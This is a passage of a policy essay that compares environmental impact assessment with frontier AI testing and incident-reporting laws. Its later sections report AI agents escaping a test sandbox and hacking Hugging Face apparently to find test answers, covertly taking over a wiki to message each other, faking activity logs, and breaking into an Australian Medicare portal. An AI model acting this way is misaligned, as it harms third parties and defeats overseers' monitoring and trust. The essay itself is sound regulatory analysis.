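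Many observers concluded that the US now had a de facto licensing system. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought that GPT-5.6 settled whether the government had singled out Anthropic or adopted a policy for the whole industry. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary order had made preapproval mandatory. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, as Anthropic had argued, but called this system "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) said that by August the administration had reportedly completed its voluntary framework and declined to publish it.

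After June 2026, developers know that an American government will stop a release, which should make them more careful. But the near miss effect also requires them to know what would get a model refused. The company with the wetland could turn its building round because the permit rules were public. If engineers know only that officials might object to a model, they can't tell which capability to remove, and their company may do better to lobby the government. The power to stop releases would probably do much more good if the government published its benchmark and the score that worries it.

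### Writing the stopping rule before the result

If the near miss effect carries over to AI, most of the benefit of required testing will come before the formal test, when developers quietly fix problems they would otherwise have to report. Selbst doubted that an assessment law could make firms think about harm early, because liability and profit give them reasons not to. His doubt seems justified for a law that requires only a document at launch.

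Timing matters somewhat less for AI than for dams, because a developer can retrain a model in weeks and nobody can move a dam. Still, the later a developer finds a problem, the fewer remedies it has. If a test on a small trial model shows that virology papers make it dangerous, the developer can leave them out of the main training run. If the same problem appears a week before launch, the practical choice is to add a filter to a model that still has the knowledge. By then the developer has also promised the model to customers, and a rival may be about to release its own.

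A law could therefore require tests on a trial model before the main training run, at one or two stages during that run, and before employees use the model widely. These tests could be short. The developer would log each result and any changes it made in response, and a regulator could read the log in confidence. The log would provide the kind of record of earlier designs that researchers of environmental assessment have mostly lacked. After a few years, a regulator could use it to distinguish developers that had fixed problems early from those that hadn't looked for any.

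The developer should also state, before the main training run, which result will stop the release. It could file a rule such as "we will not release this model if outside experts, given 200 hours, get a complete and correct protocol for any agent on the attached list." Applying any change to the rule only to the next model would close the 30-day gap in Illinois.

Such a rule could still fail, as it did in British Columbia. Assessors there had thresholds but found reasons to disregard every exceedance, and AI developers could make a version of each argument. A developer can claim that the test overstates the danger, or that a different test with a looser limit is more suitable. It can also argue that the harm already exists, as assessors did when a site had already exceeded its limit. OpenAI's April 2025 framework left room for this last argument by letting the company adjust its requirements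 if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

*The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment* recommends that governments define thresholds themselves and make them legally enforceable. AI regulators may not yet know enough to choose thresholds, and a badly chosen one could hold back a harmless model. A reasonable start would be to let developers set their own thresholds but not grant their own exceptions. If a model exceeded its threshold, the developer could still ask to release it, but someone else would have to agree and publish the reasons.

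## Courts, public disclosure and the backlash against long reports

Publishing the reasons for a decision puts pressure on the decision-maker mainly when outsiders can act on bad reasons. NEPA let outsiders criticise a draft impact statement, and they could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. Agencies responded by writing reports meant to survive a lawsuit. The reports became longer and took more time to write, and between 2023 and 2025 Congress, the White House and the Supreme Court cut back NEPA's requirements. The American AI laws give outsiders documents to read but no right to sue over them, so they will probably avoid some of NEPA's problems but also lack some of its benefits.

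### How often people sue, and how often they win

*Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) used White House records of 1,499 lawsuits filed between 2001 and 2013, or about 115 a year. It estimated that agencies made about 51,000 NEPA decisions a year, so opponents challenged about one in 450 in court. But most of those decisions were exemptions for minor actions, which few people would pay a lawyer to fight. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) looked instead at 355 big projects. Resources for the Future, a research institute, looked at solar and wind projects that needed full environmental impact statements.

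| What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|
| NEPA decisions of all kinds that ended in a lawsuit, 2001–2013 | 0.2% |
| Final statements on which a court ruled, 2001–2013 | 16% |
| Final statements that a court held inadequate, 2005–2013 | 7% |
| Large energy and transport projects that faced a lawsuit before development (studies completed 2010–2018) | 28% |
| Solar projects with full statements that faced a lawsuit | nearly a third |
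| Wind projects with full statements that faced a lawsuit | half |

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Revisiting Pro-NEPA Studies* accepts Ruple and Race's data but rejects their conclusion that people may overstate the burden of litigation. Both sides have a point because they address different questions. The top row shows that lawsuits do not overwhelm agencies in general, but the bottom row is more relevant to someone planning a wind farm. A frontier AI model is also a large and controversial project, so a law that let people sue over its testing would probably lead to litigation rates closer to those in the bottom row.

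Agencies usually win in court. In Ruple and Race's data, the government won 63 percent of outcomes and lost 19 percent, and most of the rest were settlements. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants to change the law, examined 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022 in *Understanding NEPA Litigation* and found that agencies won about 80 percent. Legal Planet called the study's reliance on appeals a fatal weakness, since many cases end in the lower court. The institute later included those courts in *The Procedural Hangover*, which covered over 1,400 cases and found that 26 percent of rulings identified a legal flaw and ordered a remedy. Challengers did better when the court ruled on whether a full environmental impact statement was adequate, winning 42 percent of such rulings between 2005 and 2013.

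### Why the threat of a lawsuit makes a report longer

*High Litigation Rates for Energy Projects* (2023), a post on the forest policy blog The Smokey Wire, quotes Bennon and Wilson's explanation that judges are far less deferential about subjects an agency left out than about subjects it studied. Suppose a highway agency writes one weak paragraph about bats. A judge will probably accept it as the agency's expert opinion, but if the agency doesn't mention bats, the judge may send the whole statement back. The agency would rather spend a few days writing than two years in court, so it adds the paragraph, and another for every other animal that a commenter has named, and opponents then look for something else that is missing.

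This rewards an agency for mentioning everything and gives it little reason to study any one thing well. It would help explain why environmental impact statements contain so much description and so few predictions, but it can't be the whole explanation, because researchers found the same weakness in countries without NEPA lawsuits.

The reports are long. In its regulations, the White House Council on Environmental Quality advised agencies to keep the text of a statement below 150 pages, or 300 for an unusually complex project. According to the council's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020), final statements averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447, and their appendices averaged another 1,042. Only 7 percent were 150 pages or shorter. The limit applied only to the main text, but even counting only those pages, just 19 percent of the statements from 2018 met it.

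It is unknown how much of this length comes from fear of lawsuits. The council lists possible legal challenges among the factors, along with complicated projects and statements that have to satisfy more than one agency, but it didn't try to measure the effect of any of them. Its figures suggest that if agencies padded their reports against lawsuits, they did most of it before the public saw the drafts. Draft statements already averaged 575 pages, and replies to public comments made up most of what agencies added afterwards.

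The reports were also slow to produce. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median of 3.2 years from the official start to the final statement for 2010 to 2018, not counting the wait for a decision. Lawsuits add to this: in the 387 appeals the Breakthrough Institute studied, an average of 4.2 years passed between publication of the review and the end of the case.

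A project can normally go ahead during a lawsuit unless a judge stops it, so 4.2 years of litigation doesn't necessarily mean 4.2 years of halted construction. Ruple and Race found only 128 cases in which a judge temporarily ordered a project to stop. But a bank may refuse to lend to a project that could still lose its permit, and court records don't show the resulting delay.

### A forest, an owl and a fire

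The Breakthrough Institute's favourite example of harmful delay also contains the best argument for the other side. In 2012 the US Forest Service finished planning the Smokey Project, which would thin and burn about 7,000 acres of the Mendocino National Forest in California to reduce wildfire risk. It wrote a short assessment and found no significant impact. An environmental group sued in September 2013 over the northern spotted owl, a threatened species. In February 2017 a court agreed that the Forest Service had not adequately analysed the owl's habitat or considered enough alternatives, and stopped the project. The Forest Service supplied the missing analysis, the court lifted its order in March 2018, and an appeals court ruled for the Forest Service in June 2019. In 2020, before substantial work had begun, the largest fire in California's history burned the entire site.

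People who credit litigation with keeping assessments honest would point out that the study was deficient and that nobody else was going to make the Forest Service fix it. Ruple and Race provide some broader evidence. Environmental groups won 35 percent of their cases in the lower courts, compared with 16 percent for other plaintiffs, which suggests that environmental groups choose their cases carefully. Agencies that wrote statements quickly tended to attract more lawsuits. The Forest Service took a median of 2.9 years and faced 1.4 times its share of lawsuits, while the Federal Highway Administration took 6.9 years and faced 0.3 times its share. But that comparison covers only eight agencies and is not statistically significant, and the Forest Service may be sued more because people care more about forests than about highways.

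Critics who blame litigation for long reports and delays would point out that the correction took years and the owls lost their forest anyway, although the Breakthrough Institute concedes that nobody can tell how much the thinning would have helped. They would add that most lawsuits change nothing because the agency wins.

The win rate can't settle this, because an agency might win either because the lawsuit was frivolous or because the fear of losing had made it write a careful report. The threat of a lawsuit probably gave the agency biologist in Serge Taylor's account much of their influence. But opponents typically sue within six months of approval, long before anyone can know whether the forecasts were right, so they challenge the text. Fifty years of litigation therefore made statements thorough on paper but did very little to make anyone check the forecasts against what happened.

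### Congress, the Supreme Court and the White House cut back

Congress acted first, using the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 to turn the advice about length into a legal limit of 150 pages, or 300 for proposals of "extraordinary complexity", excluding appendices. It also gave agencies two years to finish a statement. An agency can extend the deadline, and a company waiting for a permit can go to court if the agency misses it.

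Zapatka and Landau found that the median energy statement fell from 260 to 212 pages after the act, counting 500 words of main text as a page. But 35 percent of the later statements exceeded 300 pages. They didn't measure appendices, where an agency can put whatever it cuts from the text. The median completion time had already dropped from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.5 in 2021, and it reached 2.2 in 2024, so the deadline can't explain most of the improvement.

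The Supreme Court went further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, had approved a line to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. Its review ran to 3,600 pages, according to The New York Times' *Supreme Court Curbs Scope of Environmental Reviews* (2025). Environmental groups and a Colorado county sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled in their favor, holding that the board should also have studied the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage.

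In May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0, with three justices giving separate reasons. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held that courts must give agencies "substantial" deference in NEPA cases and that the board did not have to study other projects "separate in time or place" from its own. Justice Kavanaugh also endorsed the explanation given here for long reports. In a passage quoted by the law firm Fredrikson, he blamed court rulings for leading "litigation-averse agencies" to "prepare ever longer" statements.

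Lawyers disagree about how much the decision changed. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) says the Court may have clarified the standard, modified it or invented a new one. Lazarus (2025), in *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta*, fears that the decision's reasoning could help unravel environmental law more broadly.

The White House council withdrew its NEPA regulations in April 2025, a few months after an appeals court questioned whether it had ever had the power to issue binding ones. The regulations set out the minimum contents of a review, and opponents used them to show that a step was missing. Guidance replaced them, and Carlton Fields' *NEPA*, a law firm's commentary, explains that guidance is much harder for challengers to use because it doesn't bind anyone. The Environmental Protection Agency has also narrowed its reviews of other agencies'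 statements. In June 2026 it told staff to confine them to the EPA's own statutory responsibilities, the National Law Review reports.

Challengers have done badly since the ruling. Agencies won 12 of the 13 appeals that the National Association of Environmental Professionals counted between the ruling and the end of 2025. *Recent U.S. Case Law* (Danko, 2026) reported that agencies had won every appeal so far in 2026 and that opponents were filing few. Agencies already won about four in five appeals before the ruling, so the bigger change may be that opponents bring fewer cases. In Inside EPA's *Environmentalists Reassess NEPA Strategy After String Of Court Losses* (2025), environmentalists said they had become more cautious about suing. *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) adds that courts now apply the ruling to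 shorter assessments as well as full statements, so it covers far more decisions.

### When a language model writes the chapter on fish

The federal government also hopes to speed up reviews with AI. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory runs a project called PermitAI for this purpose, and has converted more than 120,000 NEPA documents into a form computers can read. Language models can draft a statement faster than a team of consultants. They can also produce padding with almost no effort, and the page limits don't cover appendices.

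A less obvious harm is that an agency may decide it can do without its fisheries scientist if a model can write a respectable chapter on fish. For Taylor, the main benefit of the report was having that scientist in planning meetings. An AI developer that has its own model write the risk report could lose its specialists in the same way. But models also help outsiders, since a small group that could never have read 3,600 pages can now have a model search them for gaps and contradictions.

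### What outsiders can see and contest under the AI laws

Only the state attorney general can enforce Illinois's AI law, and private parties cannot use it to sue a developer for poor testing, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The California and New York laws also leave enforcement to state officials. The public can read the documents that developers must publish, but none of the three laws requires a developer to publish a draft or answer comments.

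Illinois lets the public report safety incidents, but the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text requires the state to review developers' reports and only allows it to review anyone else's. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours in Illinois and New York and within 15 days in California. Illinois exempts the reports from freedom of information requests. Starting in 2029, the public will get an annual summary with the details combined and anonymized.

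The developer makes the redactions, even in the state's copy of the audit report, and may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The attorney general could sue a developer for redacting too much, on the grounds that the published document doesn't comply with the law, but would have to suspect this without seeing what was removed. The developer must keep the full version, so a court could order the developer to produce it.

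Anyone a model injures can still sue for damages under ordinary law, and could use a published framework as evidence that the developer broke its own rules. Such lawsuits put some pressure on developers, but they come after the harm and would do little about a risk that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

In Europe, the AI Office sees the full safety report, while the public sees at most a summary. The AI Act gives companies that build products on someone else's model the right to complain to the office, and it lets a panel of independent scientists send the office warnings. These rules don't let campaign groups force the Commission to act.

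The American government's own AI testing is the least open of all. The Information reported in November 2026 that officials were still withholding details of their voluntary framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Under NEPA, by contrast, even plaintiffs who lost in court could read the review the government had relied on.

### The developers' case for secrecy

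AI developers have a better argument for secrecy than mining companies do. A fish survey rarely helps anyone cause harm, but a red team's report may contain the exact prompt that makes a model explain how to culture a pathogen, and any reader could reuse it. Even a general description can help an attacker decide which approach to spend time on. Waiting a few months before publishing doesn't make the details safe if the public has already downloaded the model, because the developer can't repair those copies.

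The risk of helping attackers justifies withholding less than developers may want. Suppose a specialist found an opening phrase that got dangerous instructions from a model in 6 of 50 attempts, and that after a repair the same phrase failed in all 200 attempts. Publishing the phrase would be reckless while any unrepaired copy remained in use. Publishing only the counts before and after the repair would give an attacker almost no help, and it would show the public that the model had a serious flaw and that the developer tested the repair. The developer could just as safely publish the number of hours spent, the version tested and the result that would have stopped the release. Illinois also allows redactions for trade secrets, which is unrelated to attackers, and a developer could easily persuade itself that an embarrassing number is a trade secret.

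The argument also does not justify redacting the state's copy. Illinois exempts any full audit report that officials hold from public records requests. It already trusts officials with summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, and only staff with a specific need may read those summaries. Hackers could still steal a full report from a state office, so officials should perhaps read the most sensitive parts at the developer's premises, as auditors may already have to.

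### Whistleblowers, independent researchers and regulators

If outsiders can't sue, somebody else has to notice when a report is wrong. Employees are best placed to do this because they would know, for example, if a manager had cancelled a test. Under the Illinois text, a developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a violation or a serious danger to the authorities, or use a contract to silence them. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

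The definition of a covered employee includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. A product engineer who sees a colleague delete test records would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The protection covers reports to officials and managers but not to journalists, so it helps only if the officials act. Europe's general whistleblower directive, which has been extended to breaches of the AI Act, protects a wider range of workers, including contractors.

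Independent researchers, unlike employees, can criticize a developer without worrying about keeping their jobs there. But developers' terms of service often forbid the attacks that red teaming consists of, and a researcher who tries them may lose their account or face legal threats. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue people who test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly, and that they set up an independent way to stop such people losing access. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to support a copyright exemption for this research, reasoning that the obstacles came from companies' control of their platforms and not from copyright law. That reasoning seems correct, so a law protecting researchers would have to deal with account bans directly.

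A safe harbour places little burden on developers, and it suits AI much better than it would suit mining, where outsiders can't enter the site and repeat the drilling. But researchers with ordinary accounts have access only to the released model. They can't examine the version without safeguards or find out whether the developer's tests took place.

Regulators can demand both, at least in Europe, and can read the details in confidence. Selbst's worry about industry capturing the regulator applies here, because outsiders can't tell whether an official who receives a report in private has understood it or just filed it. New York City's hiring law gave officials powers that they hardly used. Confidential access therefore works best alongside the other two channels, because a whistleblower or a researcher can tell the regulator where to look, and can complain in public if the regulator doesn't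 look there.

### Less bulk and less pressure

AI safety reports will probably contain less defensive padding than NEPA statements, because no plaintiff can attack what they omit. They may still be long. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 ran to about 120 pages, even though the company had no lawsuit to fear. An American agency ran the greatest legal risk when it left a subject out, but an AI developer in Illinois runs little risk by leaving out a subject that its framework never mentioned, so its lawyers should advise it to write less. Readers of AI reports may therefore find that important information is missing, rather than buried in hundreds of pages as it was in environmental statements.

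Outside pressure will also be weaker and will depend heavily on a few attorneys general and the Commission. Developers that care about their reputations will publish more than the law requires, but the others will have little reason to.

Disclosure could supply some of the missing pressure without helping attackers, if the law sorted information by how dangerous it is.

| Information | Public | Regulator |
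|---|---|---|
| Version tested, testers' access, hours, attempts and successes for each risk | At release | At release |
| Result that would have stopped the release, and any exception | At release | At release |
| General method of a successful attack | After a repair, unless it would still help with weapons | At release |
| Exact prompts and dangerous answers | Not published | At release, under secure conditions |
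| Reason for each redaction, with the auditor's opinion of it | At release | With the full text |

The auditor's opinion in the last row would give auditors a right METR already has under its agreement with Anthropic. The public could then learn that a redaction was unjustified without seeing the redacted text.

Lawmakers could also give outsiders a limited right to sue. A court would check only whether the developer had published every item in the first two rows and whether the figures matched its records. A missing number would be enough for the developer to lose, but the court would not judge whether the testing was good enough or whether the developer should have studied something else. NEPA's list of subjects was open-ended, so agencies could always protect themselves by adding pages. With a short, fixed list, a developer would gain nothing from a longer report.

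## What happens after approval

Most people who work on an environmental impact statement stop once the authority approves the project. Practitioners call the checking that should come next follow-up, which has four tasks. At a copper mine above a trout stream, for example, someone has to sample the water every month (monitoring) and compare the samples with the stream's earlier condition and the permit limits (evaluation). If copper is rising, the company has to act, perhaps by relining a pond (management). It also has to tell the agency and the people who fish downstream what the samples showed and what it did (communication). Sampling the water does not protect the stream if nobody reads the results.

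### Why nobody looks

A mining company needs a credible study to get its permit, so it pays for one. After approval, a sample that shows pollution can only cost it money. The agency's staff have moved on to new applications, which have deadlines and impatient applicants, and nobody is pressing them for results from a mine they have already approved. The consultants' contract has ended. People downstream may notice dead fish, but without earlier fish counts they can't show that the mine caused the deaths.

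The law has often required little follow-up after approval. Bradley Karkkainen, a law professor, argued in *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002) that the National Environmental Policy Act requires an ambitious forecast before the decision but almost nothing afterwards. Agencies therefore rarely monitor the results, and don't learn which of their promised measures work. Gerrard similarly complained that agencies shelve or lose their impact statements and hardly ever compare them with the outcome.

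Canada's Environmental Assessment Act of 1992 defined follow-up as verifying the accuracy of an assessment and the effectiveness of its mitigation, but it only required the responsible authority to consider whether a follow-up programme was "appropriate". Noble and Storey (2004), in *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EIA*, thought Canada had the tools to do follow-up well but lacked the legal requirements.

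### Two monitoring programmes that couldn't answer the question

Hibernia, an oil platform off Newfoundland, had a programme to check forecasts of its social and economic effects. The government approved the platform in 1986 and work began in 1990. Noble and Storey describe an audit of 86 forecasts that still applied after changes to the design. No monitoring data existed for 67 of them, and the data for another 11 were too poor to use, so the auditors could check only eight.

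Some of the missing information would have been useful at the time. The company forecast 2,265 jobs for 1994, the busiest year, but the actual number was 4,019. Anyone planning housing or schools around the site needed to know that early enough to build more.

In 1993, a review panel concluded that the monitoring programme at Rabbit Lake, a uranium mine in northern Saskatchewan, fell short of professional standards. The company told the panel that it had monitored the area for two decades and had results from about 7,000 samples of air, water, sediment, plants and fish. But it had marked out vegetation plots in 1979 that nobody could find in 1986. It had also changed its method of testing fish in 1982, 1984 and 1986, and had discarded the data from 1989 and 1990 because of quality problems. As a result, after more than ten years, there were few comparable figures on whether the mine was contaminating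 the fish that local people ate.

An AI developer could easily repeat the Rabbit Lake mistake by replacing its test questions with every new version of its model. It would accumulate thousands of results and still be unable to tell whether the model had become more dangerous. It should keep some tests unchanged, even when better ones become available.

### Bird boxes and hedgehog holes

Mitigation can fail before anyone monitors it. Many promised measures never become binding, as Tinker and colleagues found in England, and builders may ignore the ones that do. *Lost Nature* (2024), a University of Sheffield survey commissioned by the campaign group Wild Justice, checked whether housebuilders had delivered the wildlife features in their approved plans.

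The surveyors checked 42 new housing estates in five English planning districts against their plans. They found 53 percent of the promised features, or about a third excluding newly planted trees. Three-quarters of the bird and bat boxes were missing, as were 83 percent of the fence gaps for hedgehogs. Wild Justice campaigns for wildlife and had an interest in a bad result, but surveyors have little room for interpretation when checking whether a wall has a bird box.

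Trees may have done better because they help to sell houses and buyers notice when they are missing. Hardly any buyers check for bat boxes. The expense of checking is a poor explanation for the failure, since a council officer with no ecological training could have checked most of these features in an afternoon. Nobody had the job of checking, and the builder had already sold the houses.

### The watchdog at the Ekati diamond mine

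The science behind the impact statement for Ekati, a diamond mine in Canada's Northwest Territories, was not especially good. Most of the statement's forecasts about water, land and wildlife relied on a single season of fieldwork, according to research that Noble and Storey cite. Hydro-Québec, by contrast, spent three years recording conditions on the La Grande river before building two power stations there.

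Ekati did have an independent watchdog. In 1997 the company signed an environmental agreement with the federal and territorial governments that created the Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency. The agency reviews the company's monitoring, publishes its own annual assessment and makes recommendations, which the company and the regulators must answer in writing. Indigenous organisations whose people use the land appoint four of its seven directors.

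The company pays for all this, as it would pay an ordinary consultant, but the agreement requires it to keep paying even when it dislikes a report. The agency has outlasted several sales of the mine. It can't close the mine or fine anyone, and a single case doesn't prove that the lakes are cleaner than they would have been without it. But its members have had the job of reading the data for almost thirty years, and the people most exposed to the damage choose most of those members. Hibernia had a monitoring programme but no comparable body to complain when the data didn't arrive.

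### Checking the forecast or checking the goal

Noble and Storey also argue that the Canadian law was wrong to require follow-up to check whether the forecast was accurate, because people mainly want to know about outcomes, such as whether the fish are healthy. Forecasts also go out of date when projects change. One British study they cite found that 15 of 30 projects had changed design after the environmental statement was submitted, and design changes at the Redcar steelworks made 73 percent of its forecasts obsolete. Noble and Storey would have follow-up check only whether the project is meeting its environmental objectives.

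This argument is stronger for AI models, which change faster than steelworks. If a developer forecasts how a chatbot will behave and then gives it a web browser, the old forecast is of little use for the new product. An objective such as "no agent enters another organisation's computers without permission" still applies. But Noble and Storey go too far in wanting to stop checking whether forecasts were accurate. They found little evidence that such checks had improved later forecasts, but AI developers release models often enough to learn from their errors. A developer should check both its forecasts and whether it is meeting its objectives, and give priority to the objectives when people could get hurt.

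### Release as the beginning of change

New tools, altered filters and new attacks soon make a system card out of date, and when the developer must publish a new one depends largely on the developer's own rule. Customers also change models. If a hospital fine-tunes a copy on its own records, its nurses will use a version the developer never tested.

Change also begins before release. Developers run models as agents inside the company, often with fewer safeguards than customers get, and the most serious incidents of 2026 came from this internal use. An environmental regulator can reasonably start following up when construction starts, but an AI regulator that waits for release will miss months in which the model is already acting on the outside world.

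### Who must report an incident, and when

The main legal duty after release is to report incidents. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission published a template for these reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

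The American state laws have firmer reporting deadlines but a much higher threshold. In Illinois the deadlines run from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. According to Illinois Senate Democrats, the signed law has the same deadlines as the earlier bill. California also has a 24-hour deadline for the most urgent incidents (Fortune, 2026).

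| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California | Injury or death, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services |
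| New York | Very similar to California's | 72 hours | State officials |
| Illinois | Very similar to California's | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

In Illinois, the 24-hour warning goes to whichever police or safety authority suits the danger.

The reports also differ in content. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, which it can do without explaining how it will prevent a repetition. The European duty extends to corrective measures, and Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier has said that providers must be "quite precise and accurate" about them. Only the European duty therefore covers anything about how incidents are managed, beyond how they are communicated.

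### The first filings

Nobody has published a count of incident reports under any of these laws. California's first annual summary is due from January 2027, with the details combined and anonymised. According to Counsel Stack's copy, the California statute exempts individual reports from public records requests, so outsiders will have to rely on that summary or on officials who choose to talk.

Two reports to the European authorities are known, both from OpenAI. The first concerned an attack on Hugging Face. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had switched off its models' safety filters to measure how well they could hack, and had confined them to a network whose only link to the internet was a service that fetched software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached a machine with internet access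 and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

The second report concerned a dormant German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over for two months. They made roughly 18,000 posts and used the wiki to pass messages to one another. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers discovered the takeover, and OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks before the company confirmed it on September 5. Regnier confirmed that a report had arrived but would not say when, so the public can't judge whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay".

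It is unclear whether Europe could have required either report. The duties in Article 55 apply once a provider puts a model on the market, and OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack mainly to a research model it had never released. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report the attack, but that future incidents of this kind may not have to be reported. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treats it as an open question whether the act covers models that get out of a test environment.

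California received no mandatory report about the Hugging Face attack. Jonathan Snow, a senior official at the Office of Emergency Services, testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. As with New York's hiring law, the absence of reports could mean that nothing reportable happened or that companies aren't reporting.

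Snow may also have spoken too early, because later in August METR published an investigation that found agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Deceiving the developer is one of the few reporting triggers in these laws that require no injury, although the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. KQED also attributes the missing report to the law's exclusion of safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. But the closely related Illinois text exempts deception only during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and a test of hacking skill is not designed to elicit deception. A regulator could reasonably have argued that the faked logs were reportable.

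### The Medicare portal

The clearest test of these definitions is an incident that hurt nobody. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and texts that the government gave to parliament.

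| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, the agent hacks the Medicare portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| August 12 | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after searching back through "billions" of agent runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security flaws to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
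| September 11 | Staff open the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms that the flaw exists |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator find out |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

According to OpenAI's email, the agent ran commands on the server without a password, read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (quoted in SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

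Illinois's law takes effect in January 2027, so it could not have applied. But suppose it had been in force. The duty to report covers any critical safety incident involving a developer's frontier models and contains no geographical limit, so the Australian location would not have mattered. The Illinois General Assembly's text then gives four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury. Nobody touched the weights here.
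2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of conduct, but reading some files on a statistics server is nowhere near the threshold of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury. OpenAI arguably did lose control of its agent, but nobody was injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agent attacked Australia's server, and no published evidence shows that it tried to hide this from OpenAI.

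OpenAI would therefore not have had to report the breach, unless its records contain undisclosed signs of deception. The result would probably have been the same in California and New York, since Davis Wright Tremaine found their definitions of catastrophic risk virtually identical to Illinois's.

The third category could have applied if the hacked server had run hospital appointments and the intrusion had injured a patient by delaying their treatment. The agent's behaviour would have been the same. OpenAI was lucky in what the server contained, and a reporting law that depends on such luck will miss many of the cases that could warn regulators about future incidents.

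Even if the breach had been reportable, Australia might not have heard about it sooner. The 72-hour reporting period would have started when OpenAI understood what had happened, perhaps around August 12, and the report would have gone to two offices in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's text lets those offices pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. It doesn't mention foreign governments or require the developer to tell the organisation whose computers its model entered.

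OpenAI later apologised, accepting in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better. It also admitted that it should have notified the government sooner, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company has also asked California to strengthen the law that these incidents did not trigger. OpenAI is asking for rules that go beyond reporting, which suggests that lawmakers could now get stronger rules than they could in 2025.

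### Whether cheap retesting solves the problem

Follow-up will probably be the weakest stage of required AI testing, as it was for environmental assessment, unless laws fund it and trigger it automatically. Once a model is on sale, the developer gains little from looking for faults that could force it to withdraw a feature. The staff who tested the model are busy with the next one, and the state laws don't fund anyone else to do the follow-up.

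Retesting an AI system costs far less than retesting a river. A developer that keeps records can also investigate past events. OpenAI found the June breach in August because it had kept records of what its agents did, whereas a company that forgot to sample a stream in June can never recover that sample. These advantages make it hard for a developer to argue that retesting is too expensive.

But the bird boxes were cheap to check too, and a low cost helps only if someone has a reason to spend the money. Retesting also finds only problems that somebody thought to test for, and it is hard to imagine anyone including a test for whether an agent researching health spending would break into a government website.

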